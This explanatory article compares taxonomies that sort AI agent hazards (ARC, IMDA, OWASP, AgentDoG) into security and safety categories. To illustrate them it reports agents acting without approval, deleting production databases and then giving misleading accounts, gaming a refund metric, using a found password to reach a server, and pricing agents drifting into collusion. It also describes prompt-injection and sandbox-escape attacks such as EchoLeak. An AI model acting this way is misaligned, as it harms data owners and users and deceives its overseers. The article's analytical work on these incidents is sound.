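# Sorting the hazards of AI agents into security and safety categories

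## What hazard categories are and why organisations use them

Hazard categories are groups an organisation uses to sort the harmful results its AI agents could cause, such as a leaked customer file, a service outage, a false public statement or an injury. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. Teams use these categories before deploying an agent to think of what could go wrong, and after something has gone wrong to record it. Some schemes divide the categories into security (damage to systems and data) and safety (damage to people and society), though many incidents fit both.

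An incident at Meta in March 2026 illustrates the difficulty. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information. For about two hours, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data. Meta rated the event "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

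A security engineer would call this two-hour incident unauthorised access and look for the permission that had changed. A safety reviewer would start earlier, with the wrong advice, and might file the incident under misinformation. A lawyer would ask whether personal data had reached people with no right to see it, and who was responsible.

The people involved also disagreed on how to describe the incident. Meta's spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", which attributes the failure to the employee who followed the advice. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, concluded instead that the agent needed only a person's trust, not privileged access, to cause a breach. The summary of *Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database,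 a public catalogue of AI failures, qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

### The parts of an agent

Four parts of an agent matter for sorting what goes wrong with it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes them. The language model interprets a request and works out the steps. The instructions set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory holds information from earlier sessions or outside sources of knowledge. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a database or making a payment.

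An agent's tools and permissions determine much of the harm its mistakes can do. An agent that can only read a customer database can leak its contents but cannot alter them. The Meta agent could post to a forum, which was enough to cause harm.

### Failure mode, hazard, harm and risk

The Responsible AI team at GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed the *Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework* for organisations that have to manage many agents at once. The agency first issued it in July 2025. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), the paper that sets out the framework, distinguishes between failure modes and hazards, which people often confuse. A failure mode is the way a system goes wrong, and a hazard is the impact that results.

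They name three failure modes. In agent failure, the agent itself performs badly, unreliably or against its intended goal. In external manipulation, someone tricks the agent, often by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks or is inadequate. The same hazard, such as a leak of customer records, could arise in any of these ways and would need a different repair each time. The agent might misread a request and email the wrong file, an attacker might hide a command in a web page, or a login service might accept forged credentials.

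Harm is the damage and whoever or whatever suffers it, such as a patient who stops taking a medicine or a company that loses its bookings. IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, so organisations can compare a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance on one scale. People also use "a risk" to mean a single entry in a risk register, an organisation's list of risks with a rating, an owner and controls for each.

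Khoo and colleagues require each such line to start from an element of the system (a part of the agent, an aspect of the design, or a capability such as running code), go through a failure mode, and end in at least one hazard. In one of their examples, "Overwhelming the database with poor, inefficient, or repeated queries", the element is the agent's capability to manage files and data, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazards are to the application and the infrastructure.

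### Two meanings of "hazard"

Engineers who work on aircraft and power stations use "hazard" to mean something that comes before the harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A loss can involve anything the people concerned value, such as life, property, reputation or sensitive information.

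Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear plant. Whether anyone dies depends on whether radioactive material is released, which way the wind blows and how near the city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city's location, but they can control the release. Leveson and Thomas call the release the hazard and the deaths the loss, because designers can only work on what lies inside the boundary of their system. Defining hazards this way also lets designers restate a hazard as a requirement, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

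In this sense, the hazard at Meta was that engineers without authorisation could read user data. Reversing that statement gives a requirement that somebody can build and test, namely that only authorised engineers can read user data. The loss would be whatever resulted from the exposure, such as a copied file or the disclosure of a customer's secret, and Meta reported no such loss. A company that counts any internal exposure as a leak would call the exposure itself a loss, and Leveson and Thomas leave that choice to the stakeholders. In the ARC Framework, the exposure is already the hazard because it is what the failure produced.

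ARC's use of "hazard" is looser than the engineers'. Some of the things its nine categories cover, like physical harm to a user, are losses in Leveson's sense, while others, like an intruder's extra permissions, are states that may or may not lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas also warn against describing a hazard with words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", because they don't specify the bad condition. Khoo and colleagues use both, in "unsafe and discriminatory content" and "unintended use of applications". This would be a serious fault in an aircraft specification but matters less in a list of prompts for a meeting. A team that wants testable requirements will still have to rewrite each hazard as a definite condition of its own system.

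The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "hazard" in a third way. In its monitor of AI incidents, an "incident" is harm that has happened and a "hazard" is harm that might happen. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) classes the Meta case as an incident because the exposure actually happened. That text is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Anyone comparing figures for "hazards" across these sources first has to find out which of the three meanings each source uses.

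### The ARC Framework's nine categories

Security people have long judged systems by three properties. Confidentiality means only those entitled to read data can read it. The exposure at Meta broke confidentiality. Integrity means data and systems stay correct. An agent that invents a stock figure and writes it into an inventory breaks integrity without any attacker, and later steps may then order far too much or too little stock. Availability means people who need a system or its data can reach them.

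One event can damage more than one property. In 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to the AI-generated account in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The 30-hour outage was a failure of availability, and the loss of reservations and customer records was also a failure of integrity.

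GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems*, the web page that accompanies the paper, defines security hazards as threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, data and infrastructure. It defines safety hazards as risks to human well-being, society and the responsible use of AI. It puts four categories under security and five under safety.

| Group | Category | What it covers |
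|---|---|---|
| Security | Data | Leaks, corruption or ransom of files and databases, including personal data |
| Security | Application | Software that fails, stops serving its users or gives an attacker a back door |
| Security | Infrastructure and network | Overload, eavesdropping or intrusion on networks and servers |
| Security | Identity and access management | Impersonation, unauthorised control and privilege escalation (gaining permissions beyond those granted) |
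| Safety | Illegal and CBRNE activities | Crime such as fraud or smuggling, and activities involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials |
| Safety | Discriminatory or hateful content | Hate speech, slurs and biased decisions |
| Safety | Inappropriate content | Vulgar, violent or sexual material, or encouragement of self-harm or illegal acts |
| Safety | Compromised user safety | Physical or psychological harm to users, through wrong information or through an agent's actions |
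| Safety | Misrepresentation | False information that spreads, or that nobody corrects before it causes further errors |

Khoo and colleagues caution that the table's distinction between safety and security serves "solely as a heuristic for comprehensive risk identification" and should not be read as "a rigid taxonomic principle". In other words, it is a rule of thumb to help people look for risks. On the web page, GovTech Singapore says it is not offering a complete or rigid taxonomy.

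The table is therefore better judged by whether it helps people think of dangers they would otherwise have missed than by whether two of its rows overlap. Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical agents, a research assistant and a builder of simple web apps, and find 38 applicable risks for one and 48 for the other. They leave empirical validation of the register's risks and controls to future work. The examples show that a team can follow the procedure, but not how much it would overlook.

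### What the categories are for

The ARC table is best suited to prompting ideas. A team takes one element of its agent, picks a failure mode and goes through the nine hazards, asking what could happen. The paper has 20 elements (four components, three aspects of design and 13 capabilities), so three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations. Many of these make no sense. Instructions, for instance, cannot malfunction in the way a tool can. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. GovTech Singapore's public register lists 46 risks, and a single entry often covers several hazards. Overlap between hazards is not a problem for this use, because a team that thinks of the same leak under both data and application loses only a minute.

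Overlap between categories causes more problems once each category has an owner. Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). A home address is personal data, so the case could go to the privacy team. Sending a stranger to the seller's home without his agreement is also a matter of user safety, which in a large company probably belongs to another team. Each team may reasonably assume that the other is handling it. Categories used to assign owners need to match the organisation chart, even where its divisions make little conceptual sense, or come with a rule for deciding who takes a case that fits more than one category.

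Choosing controls from the hazard alone is even harder. One risk in the ARC register is prompt injection through malicious websites. Khoo and colleagues list its hazards as "all", since an agent under an attacker's direction might leak data, insult a customer or help with a fraud. They recommend controls that screen incoming web content, and these are the same whichever result the attacker wants. Organisations can identify such controls from the failure mode and the capability. The hazard category is more useful for choosing controls that limit damage after a failure. A backup beyond the agent's reach would have helped PocketOS whether the deletion came from a misunderstanding or an attack.

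Counting incidents, unlike brainstorming, requires one main category for each case, or an explicit rule about multiple labels, so that the totals are meaningful. Khoo and colleagues assign the deletion of database tables to both data and application, so an analyst using their scheme would count PocketOS twice unless a rule picked a primary label. The OECD's monitor uses broader headings based on the type of harm. It lists PocketOS under "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", and the Meta exposure under "Human or fundamental rights". These headings let a statistician compare an agent's mistake with any other kind of AI failure. They are of little use to an engineer, because a deleted database and a fraudulent refund both count as economic harm.

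Published schemes differ because each was made for particular people and a particular job. Khoo and colleagues describe the guide from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, as a list of threats and attack surfaces for security engineers, and their own ARC Framework as a view of capabilities for the people who govern AI across an organisation. IMDA's scheme, written for organisations that deploy agents, has five headings: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The ARC Framework has nine. The Meta case fits three of IMDA's headings, since the agent gave wrong advice, posted it without approval, and so helped to expose data. The ARC table has no obvious row for the posting without approval, because its rows cover the results of an agent's actions rather than the actions themselves.

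## Choosing what to sort: causes, events or harms

A team sorting agent incidents first has to decide whether its categories describe causes, events or harms. The cause is whatever set the incident off, such as an instruction hidden in an email. The event is what the agent observably did, such as forwarding a month of correspondence to a stranger. The harm is the resulting damage. A list could work with any one of these, but mixing them causes problems.

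Many lists mix causes with their results. OWASP's 2025 list of top risks for applications built on language models, which Sotiropoulos sets out in *Agentic Security* (2026), has entries for both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. An injection is a way into the system and often leads to a disclosure. If an injected instruction makes an agent email a customer file to an outsider, an analyst using this list must either choose between two correct entries or count the incident twice. Two analysts who choose differently will get different totals from the same incidents.

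*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about software that monitors agents, makes this objection to lists that put prompt injection beside unauthorised access. But the paper makes the same mistake with unauthorised access, which its introduction treats as the real-world consequence of a risk and its next section treats as a way the risk appears in the agent's behaviour.

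### Prompt injection and the label "all"

Khoo and colleagues tag prompt injection through malicious websites as "all". The tag is accurate but useless for sorting, because a manager who filters the register for any hazard, whether threats to user safety, hate speech or network intrusion, will find the injection entry.

The "all" tag also makes the risk hard to score. In their worked example of a research assistant, Khoo and colleagues rate this risk 4 out of 5 for impact and 5 out of 5 for likelihood. They justify the impact score by saying that manipulation could lead to a range of safety and security risks and to reputational loss. That one impact score therefore has to cover a leaked contract, an abusive summary and anything else an attacker might want. The assistant can plan, converse and search the web, but it cannot make payments or manage systems. The hazards it could cause depend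 much more on those capabilities than on the injection, and the tag does not show this.

A register entry written around an event would be more useful. "The agent sends internal documents to an outside address after reading a web page" has a clear hazard (data) and failure mode (external manipulation), and an obvious control, which is to restrict where the agent can send things. The register would need more entries, though, because one injection risk would become several.

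The draft register that accompanies the ARC paper lists both causes and events. "Vague or underspecified instructions" is a cause, and "Unintended overwriting or deletion of files or data" is an event. "Inability to audit failures due to missing decision traces" is neither, since missing records don't cause an incident and don't usually result from one. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into making a payment, the incident matches both "Prompt injection via malicious websites" and "Unauthorised execution of business transactions". Anyone who uses the register to count incidents will need a rule for choosing between matching entries.

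### The three ARC failure modes

The ARC Framework does have a separate place for causes, which is the failure mode. GovTech Singapore gives examples of each of the three:

- **Agent failure.** A customer service agent starts refunding every complaint without checking any of them, because refunds raise its "resolution rate". Nobody has attacked it and its tools work properly.
- **External manipulation.** An email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the last 30 days of messages to an attacker, and the agent complies.
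- **Tool or resource malfunction.** A customer database begins to time out for 30 seconds at a time. The software connecting the agent to it has no proper way to retry, so a batch of 100 requests ends in failed transactions and inconsistent data.

Failure modes help teams estimate likelihood in a way that hazards cannot. Khoo and colleagues advise teams to consider how easily someone could reproduce the failure and how much access an attacker would need. Teams can answer those questions for a hidden email instruction, but there is no single answer for "data breach" because one could happen in many ways.

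The boundaries are less clear when an attacker works through a tool. GovTech Singapore describes a payment agent that relies on an outside login service. Attackers compromise the service, it accepts forged credentials, and the agent authorises fraudulent payments. GovTech Singapore files this under tool malfunction but files poisoned training data under external manipulation, even though attackers corrupt something the agent relies on in both cases. The intended distinction may be between deceiving the agent and breaking something it relies on, but a compromised service that returns malicious text does both and fits the website's descriptions of both modes.

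The simplest solution is to let an analyst record more than one failure mode. Banks already treat causes this way.

### How banks separate causes from events

Banks keep records of operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems rather than from bad loans or market movements. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) applies the structure of those records to AI agents. This self-published proposal by a practitioner illustrates its method with two invented scenarios and reports no trial on real incidents, so its value lies in the rules it sets out.

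An incident may have several causes, and the analyst records all of them. The analyst then records exactly one primary event, so that the incident is counted once in the totals, and every material impact, so that no loss is left out. "Impact" here means a consequence for the business, which includes harm to customers as well as lost revenue and regulatory trouble. An organisation that cares about harm to outsiders for its own sake would want to record that separately.

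In one of the scenarios, an attacker feeds false information into a customer support database until the agent recommends a competitor's product. Two causes are that nothing checks the integrity of the agent's memory and that the system keeps no record of where each piece of information came from, so the agent can't tell verified facts from planted ones. The event is incorrect customer guidance. The impacts are customer harm, lost revenue and damage to the company's reputation, and a regulator might also get involved if the agent gave financial advice.

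The separation also settles some questions about who is responsible for what. Politano assigns technical causes to engineering and security teams and events to the business lines that deploy the agents, while senior management and the board decide how much risk to accept. A business line is therefore responsible for a wrongful payment whatever its cause, and cannot pass it to the security team because a prompt injection triggered it.

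Having exactly one primary event requires tests for deciding between similar events, and Politano supplies two.

The test for data is whether it crossed the trust boundary, which separates the systems and people an organisation trusts from everyone else. Data that reaches an external system or a third party counts as exfiltration, while data that reaches an unauthorised person inside the organisation counts as leakage. The exposure at Meta would be leakage, because the people who could see the data were Meta's own engineers. The home address that Meta's Muse agent gave to a Marketplace buyer would be exfiltration, which is an odd use of the word because nobody stole the address. The test is still a good one, because an investigator can usually find out where the data went. The organisation has to decide beforehand whether contractors and cloud suppliers are inside the boundary.

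An agent's action is unauthorised execution if an adversary caused it through an injected instruction, and an autonomous policy violation if the agent exceeded its limits without outside manipulation.

This second test reintroduces the problem that the scheme is meant to solve. If an agent pays an invoice above its spending limit, the payment, the recipient and the loss are the same whether or not a malicious document prompted it. Under Politano's test, an analyst cannot name the event until someone has established the cause, and must rename it if evidence of an injection turns up later. The article's conclusion also conflicts with the test, since it describes the operational risk as the unauthorised action regardless of what triggered it. It would be more consistent to have one event, "action outside the agent's authority", and to record the adversary under causes.

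The scheme still needs a test to distinguish a third pair of events, external fraud and unauthorised execution. In Politano's other scenario, a user exploits weak identity checks to get a large refund. The article calls this "external fraud", but it describes the agent as executing a transaction that nobody had properly authorised, which sounds very much like unauthorised execution. Teams that adopt the scheme should expect to write more tests of this kind as cases come in.

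### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025, covering what it describes as the most critical security risks facing autonomous and agentic AI systems. Politano treats all ten entries as causes, but only about half of them are.

The descriptions in this table follow Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list. The last column applies the distinction between cause, event and harm, which OWASP does not use to organise the entries.

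| Entry | What goes wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in an email, document or another agent's output steers the agent towards an attacker's goal | Cause |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Event |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires more authority than it should have, and uses it | Cause and event |
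| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent trusts an outside tool, prompt or agent that can alter its behaviour | Cause |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Event |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent later treats as fact | Cause |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages that someone has forged, altered or replayed | Cause |
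| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Event |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent's confident explanation and approves something harmful | Cause |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | Cause and event |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Goal hijack could count as an event because something happens to the agent, although nobody can observe a changed goal directly. In Sotiropoulos's example, a variant of the EchoLeak attack, a user asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise an email thread. A message hidden in the thread leads Copilot to send earlier emails and attachments outside the organisation. An investigator would see the outgoing emails in the logs and trace them back to the hidden message.

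Tool misuse is easier to place. In one example, an attacker submits a crafted request to "clean old items", and the agent deletes valid records and emails the affected data to an outsider. The request is the cause, and the deletion and the email are events. In the EchoLeak variant, an agent also does damage with an email function it is permitted to use, so the variant fits ASI02 as well as ASI01.

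Identity and privilege abuse combines a cause with an event. In Sotiropoulos's example, the cause is a leak: a coding assistant's powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores code, reaches an agent with fewer privileges. The event occurs when an attacker gets that agent to make a private code repository public. Organisations could prevent the leak before any incident occurs, which is a good reason to record it separately.

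In supply chain vulnerabilities, an attacker plants misleading details in an outside tool, and the agent mistakes the tool's output for guidance on what to do next. Insecure communication between agents is similar, but the misleading content comes from an attacker posing as another agent. Both entries describe weaknesses that exist before anything happens. Memory poisoning can also lie dormant, as in an attack on Google's Gemini where planted text led to wrong answers weeks later.

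Unexpected code execution is an event with an unusually clear trace. In the example, the agent Auto-GPT reads instructions on a web page to download and run a script, and follows them. The script escapes its isolated environment and runs on the host computer.

Cascading failure describes how an event spreads, and almost anything could start it. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents then shut down parts of the network. The slide's explanation of how cascades occur is almost word for word the one given for memory poisoning. This is probably a copying error, but a poisoned memory could start a cascade, and the same incident would then belong under both headings.

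Trust exploitation is a cause because the damage comes from what a person does after trusting the agent. For example, a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment after an assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry had influenced that verification, so the case also fits ASI06.

"Rogue agent" is the hardest entry to place because it describes the agent more than anything the agent did. An investigator who uses the label both diagnoses a cause (the agent was misaligned or compromised) and reports an event (it acted outside its purpose).

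None of the ten entries names a harm. This is reasonable for security engineers, who need to know what to fix. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entries as responses to real incidents and names an incident for six of the ten. The list is a good source of entries for a "causes" column if the team moves tool misuse and code execution elsewhere. It is a poor basis for incident statistics, because many attacks involve several entries but lead to one result.

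### Singapore's five risk types

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its January 2026 version discusses sources of risk, such as faulty planning and compromised tools, in one section and types of risk in another. IMDA calls the five types "negative outcomes", and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) likewise treats them as consequences of agent malfunction, but their definitions suggest that most of the five are events.

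Erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, are things an agent does. IMDA adds that the harm depends on the action. A wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health, and flawed code may give an attacker a way in. In both examples, the harm comes after the event that the category names.

Unauthorised actions are also events. An investigator can identify one by comparing the agent's log with its permissions and the company's rules, without knowing whether anyone was harmed. Biased or unfair actions, such as a skewed choice of suppliers, are events too, although their definition includes the unfair result. An investigator may need to examine hundreds of decisions to find the bias.

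IMDA defines data breaches as actions that expose or manipulate sensitive data. It says a breach could result from an attack or from an agent failing to recognise data as sensitive. Unlike Politano's second test, this keeps the cause out of the category. Disruption to connected systems comes closest to being a harm, because an outage is both an event and, for the people who depend on the system, the damage itself.

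The five types still overlap. Three describe what was wrong with an action (it was mistaken, forbidden or unfair) and two describe what the action affected (data or systems). IMDA's example of disruption is an agent deleting a production codebase, which would presumably also be erroneous, and unauthorised if the agent needed approval. IMDA gives no rule for choosing between the types, and does not need one to alert organisations to possible outcomes. A company that adopts the five as incident categories would need such a rule. For example, it could classify an incident by what the action affected where possible, and use "erroneous" or "unauthorised" only for the rest.

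Version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated in June, keeps all five. IMDA revised the document after feedback from more than 60 companies. Most changes to the definitions are small. The entry on data breaches now covers agents wrongly modifying data as well as leaking it, and the entry on unauthorised actions now covers an agent that ignores an explicit human instruction to seek approval.

The larger change is a new section on systemic and multi-agent risks. The January version discussed cascading errors among the sources of risk. The May version treats them, and the speed at which agents act, as factors that increase the five existing risks. OWASP gives cascades a separate entry. IMDA's treatment seems better for counting, because a cascade that ends in an outage can be counted under disruption, with a note about how it spread.

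Some of the new material doesn't fit the five types. IMDA describes pricing agents from different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Each price change might be correct, authorised and fair on its own. No data leaks and no system fails, but customers pay more. A scheme that sorts single events has no obvious place for this, while one that sorts harms could record it as an economic loss to customers.

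### Recording several things about one case

A team could record causes, events and harms, since all three matter. *AgentDoG* turns this into a formal scheme. For each case, an analyst or a program identifies where the risk came from, how it appeared in the agent's behaviour, and what real-world harm it caused.

The risk source has eight categories, including malicious instructions from a user, instructions hidden in a web page, corrupted output from a tool, and failures of the agent itself. The failure mode has 14, such as acting without confirmation, choosing a malicious tool, skipping a required step and giving out false information. The harm has ten, including loss of privacy, financial loss, physical injury and unfair allocation. These 32 definitions allow 1,120 combinations. An equally specific flat list would need an entry for each combination, which would make it unmanageable.

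The three dimensions are only partly independent of each other, although the paper calls them orthogonal. An agent with the failure mode "unauthorized information disclosure" will usually also cause "privacy and confidentiality harm", so the harm label adds little. It adds much more for a failure such as skipping a required step, which could waste a few hours or kill a patient.

It is also easy to put a label on the wrong axis. One sample answer in the paper lists "Security & System Integrity Harm", a harm category, as the risk source and "Improper Tool Use", a failure mode, as the harm. If the scheme's own designers can make this mistake, a busy incident team is likely to make it too, so a form should offer only the valid options for each field.

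*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks along four dimensions, written as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. S is the surface affected, such as the agent's memory or its tools. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, such as the one between the agent and an outside service. P is the security property that the attack violates, and A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the attack, such as a single agent or a group. An attack can have several labels on each dimension.

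Baek and colleagues developed the scheme from 66 studies to compare the threats people have described with those researchers have tested. The 22 experimental studies with public materials focus on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. They give less attention to threats that persist over time or involve groups of agents. Baek and colleagues caution that this pattern describes only the studies they selected. A flat list of attacks could not have shown the imbalance because it would not have recorded the agents' architecture.

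The scheme is less suitable for an incident register. The architecture label records where someone has tested an attack, which is of little use to a company that has just been attacked. The scheme has no dimension for harm beyond the violated security property, and accidents such as the PocketOS deletion involve no attack to trace. The labels also record the parts of an attack but not their order. In one attack that Baek and colleagues describe, malicious content comes in through a tool, corrupts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later prompts an unauthorised action. An investigator would need a written timeline to record that sequence.

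Neither paper shows whether extra dimensions lead to better decisions. The Shanghai laboratory evaluates its monitoring models on 500 synthetic records of agents at work, half safe and half unsafe. It tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour and identify the categories involved, and it reports state-of-the-art performance for its own models. High scores on these tasks would show that software can assign the labels, but not that a team with three labels repairs agents faster, or prevents more incidents, than a team with one. The laboratory also generated the records by choosing a category from each dimension and building a case around them, so the cases fit the scheme by design and real incidents will fit it less neatly.

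### One incident under both approaches

In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself and ran the command to carry it out. It then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion.

In the OWASP list, this case falls under ASI10, Rogue Agents, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of that entry. Classifying it takes one decision and perhaps a minute. The label marks the case as serious and points engineers to guidance on agents that depart from their instructions, but someone who later reads only the label would not know that a database had disappeared.

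Under *AgentDoG*, the risk source would be an inherent failure of the agent, because nobody appears to have attacked it. The failure mode would be an unconfirmed or over-privileged action. The harm would probably be to security and system integrity, although the database's owner might reasonably choose financial harm. These labels show that the agent did something damaging without approval and that no attacker was involved, which suggests requiring confirmation for deletions and removing the agent's permission to make them in production.

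The three labels still leave out the misleading responses. *AgentDoG* has a failure mode for false or misleading information, but its labelling procedure allows only one primary label on each dimension, and here that label goes to the deletion. Politano's rule of one primary event has the same effect. Yet the misleading responses may have been more worrying than the deletion, since people can restore a backup only once they know they need it. A register could record such responses in a secondary event field that analysts can search but leave out of the totals.

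A second case makes the advantage of the longer record clearer. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database had misinterpreted a routine task. An analyst using the OWASP list might call it a rogue agent, or might find that label too strong for a misunderstanding and choose tool misuse, even though that entry mostly covers manipulation by attackers. The two deletions could then fall under different headings. The three-part scheme would probably give both cases the same labels, so a company searching for unconfirmed actions that harmed its systems would find both.

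The longer record takes more work to produce. The Shanghai laboratory had four AI models label every record in its test set, and for 227 of the 500 they disagreed even about whether the agent had behaved unsafely. Two human experts reviewed each of those, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. Few companies could do this for every incident. The cause is also the hardest part to establish, because analysts need logs of what the agent read before it acted. *AgentDoG* has no category for an unknown source, so analysts without good logs may be tempted to blame the agent by default.

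A company with limited time could make the event a required entry, since it is usually visible in the logs on the first day. It could add the harm once it knows who was affected, and mark the cause "unknown" until an investigation is finished.

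## Drawing the line between security and safety

After recording what an agent did and who suffered, a team using a two-part scheme must still file the case under security or safety. People decide using one of two tests, often without saying which. Under the adversary test, an incident is a security matter if somebody set out to cause it and a safety matter if nobody did. Under the damage test, it is a security matter if the damage falls on systems or data and a safety matter if it falls on people or society. The tests usually give the same result for a stolen file or bad advice, but they give different results for an accident like the PocketOS deletion.

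### Who uses which test

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two categories by whether an adversary is involved. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. Wrong medical advice caused by gaps in a model's training is therefore a safety failure, while a prompt injection that makes a model write malicious code is a security failure. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar distinction in the nuclear industry, where negotiators have used "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for stopping malicious people.

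Microsoft relies mainly on the damage test. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy in which security failures lead to a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures often harm users or society. The taxonomy's example of a safety failure is a system that gives some users worse service than others without being instructed to.

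The ARC table also follows the damage test. One of GovTech Singapore's security examples is an agent that keeps starting heavy tasks until it overwhelms the cloud servers, with no attacker involved. In one of its safety examples, a user deliberately gets round an agent's restrictions ("jailbreaking") and obtains instructions for making controlled substances.

Many definitions mix the two tests. Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. An agent that accidentally wipes its own company's database fits neither description very well. The words also change meaning between industries. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Chinese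 and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so an international company can't assume that all its offices start from the same distinction.

### Four events under both tests

The four events in this table are invented.

| Event | Adversary test | Damage test |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email contains hidden text, and the agent that reads it sends a customer list to an outsider | Security: somebody planted the text | Security: the list is no longer confidential |
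| An agent with the job of clearing out test records deletes live orders instead | Safety: nobody intended it | Security: the company has lost data |
| A clinic's agent tells a patient to take double the correct dose | Safety: nobody intended it | Safety: the patient may come to harm |
| An agent compiling a sales report has no access to a server, finds an employee's password in a file and logs in with it | Safety, unless the agent itself counts as an adversary | Security: the agent has access that nobody gave it |

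The tests give the same answer for the leaked list and the wrong dose, but different answers for the deleted orders. The answer for the borrowed password depends on whether an agent can be an adversary. The tests would also disagree, in the other direction, if an attacker had planted the wrong dose on a web page that the agent read. Under the adversary test, it would be a security matter, but the patient would still be the one at risk.

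Both tests are harder to apply than they appear in the table. The damage test is difficult because one kind of damage can lead to another. If fraudsters start calling customers on the leaked list, the incident has harmed people as well as data. A team using this test needs a rule for such cases, such as classifying each incident by what was harmed first and recording later harm separately.

The adversary test depends on intent, which an investigator may never establish. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which ordinary users send a chatbot provocative messages out of curiosity or for fun, and they cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Those users were neither attackers in the usual sense nor innocent users of the product.

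The choice of test can also change how seriously people take a finding. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over jailbreaks in which critics argued that a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions were too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher could answer that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure however poor the instructions are. The critics' argument was based on the models of 2024, so a company that accepted it would need to check again with each new model, whereas a company that protected the guardrail for its own sake would already be working on the problem.

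### The case for separate halves

The best reason to keep security and safety apart is that a control can work well against accidents and fail against an attacker. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the recipient repeats the calculation to see whether noise has altered anything. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who changes the message on purpose, because they can calculate a new one to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender would need a code that depends on a secret key.

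The two kinds of failure also call for different evidence. If a certain sequence of requests makes an agent leak a file, and that sequence comes up by chance once in a million requests, a company handling 1,000 requests a day would expect one leak in nearly three years. An attacker who knows the sequence can cause a leak at any time. For this reason, Qi and colleagues say, safety work usually tries to reduce the average loss and security work the worst loss an adversary can inflict. In symbols, a safety team minimises E[L], the expected loss over the situations the agent normally meets, while a security team minimises max L, the largest loss over all the attacks available to an adversary.

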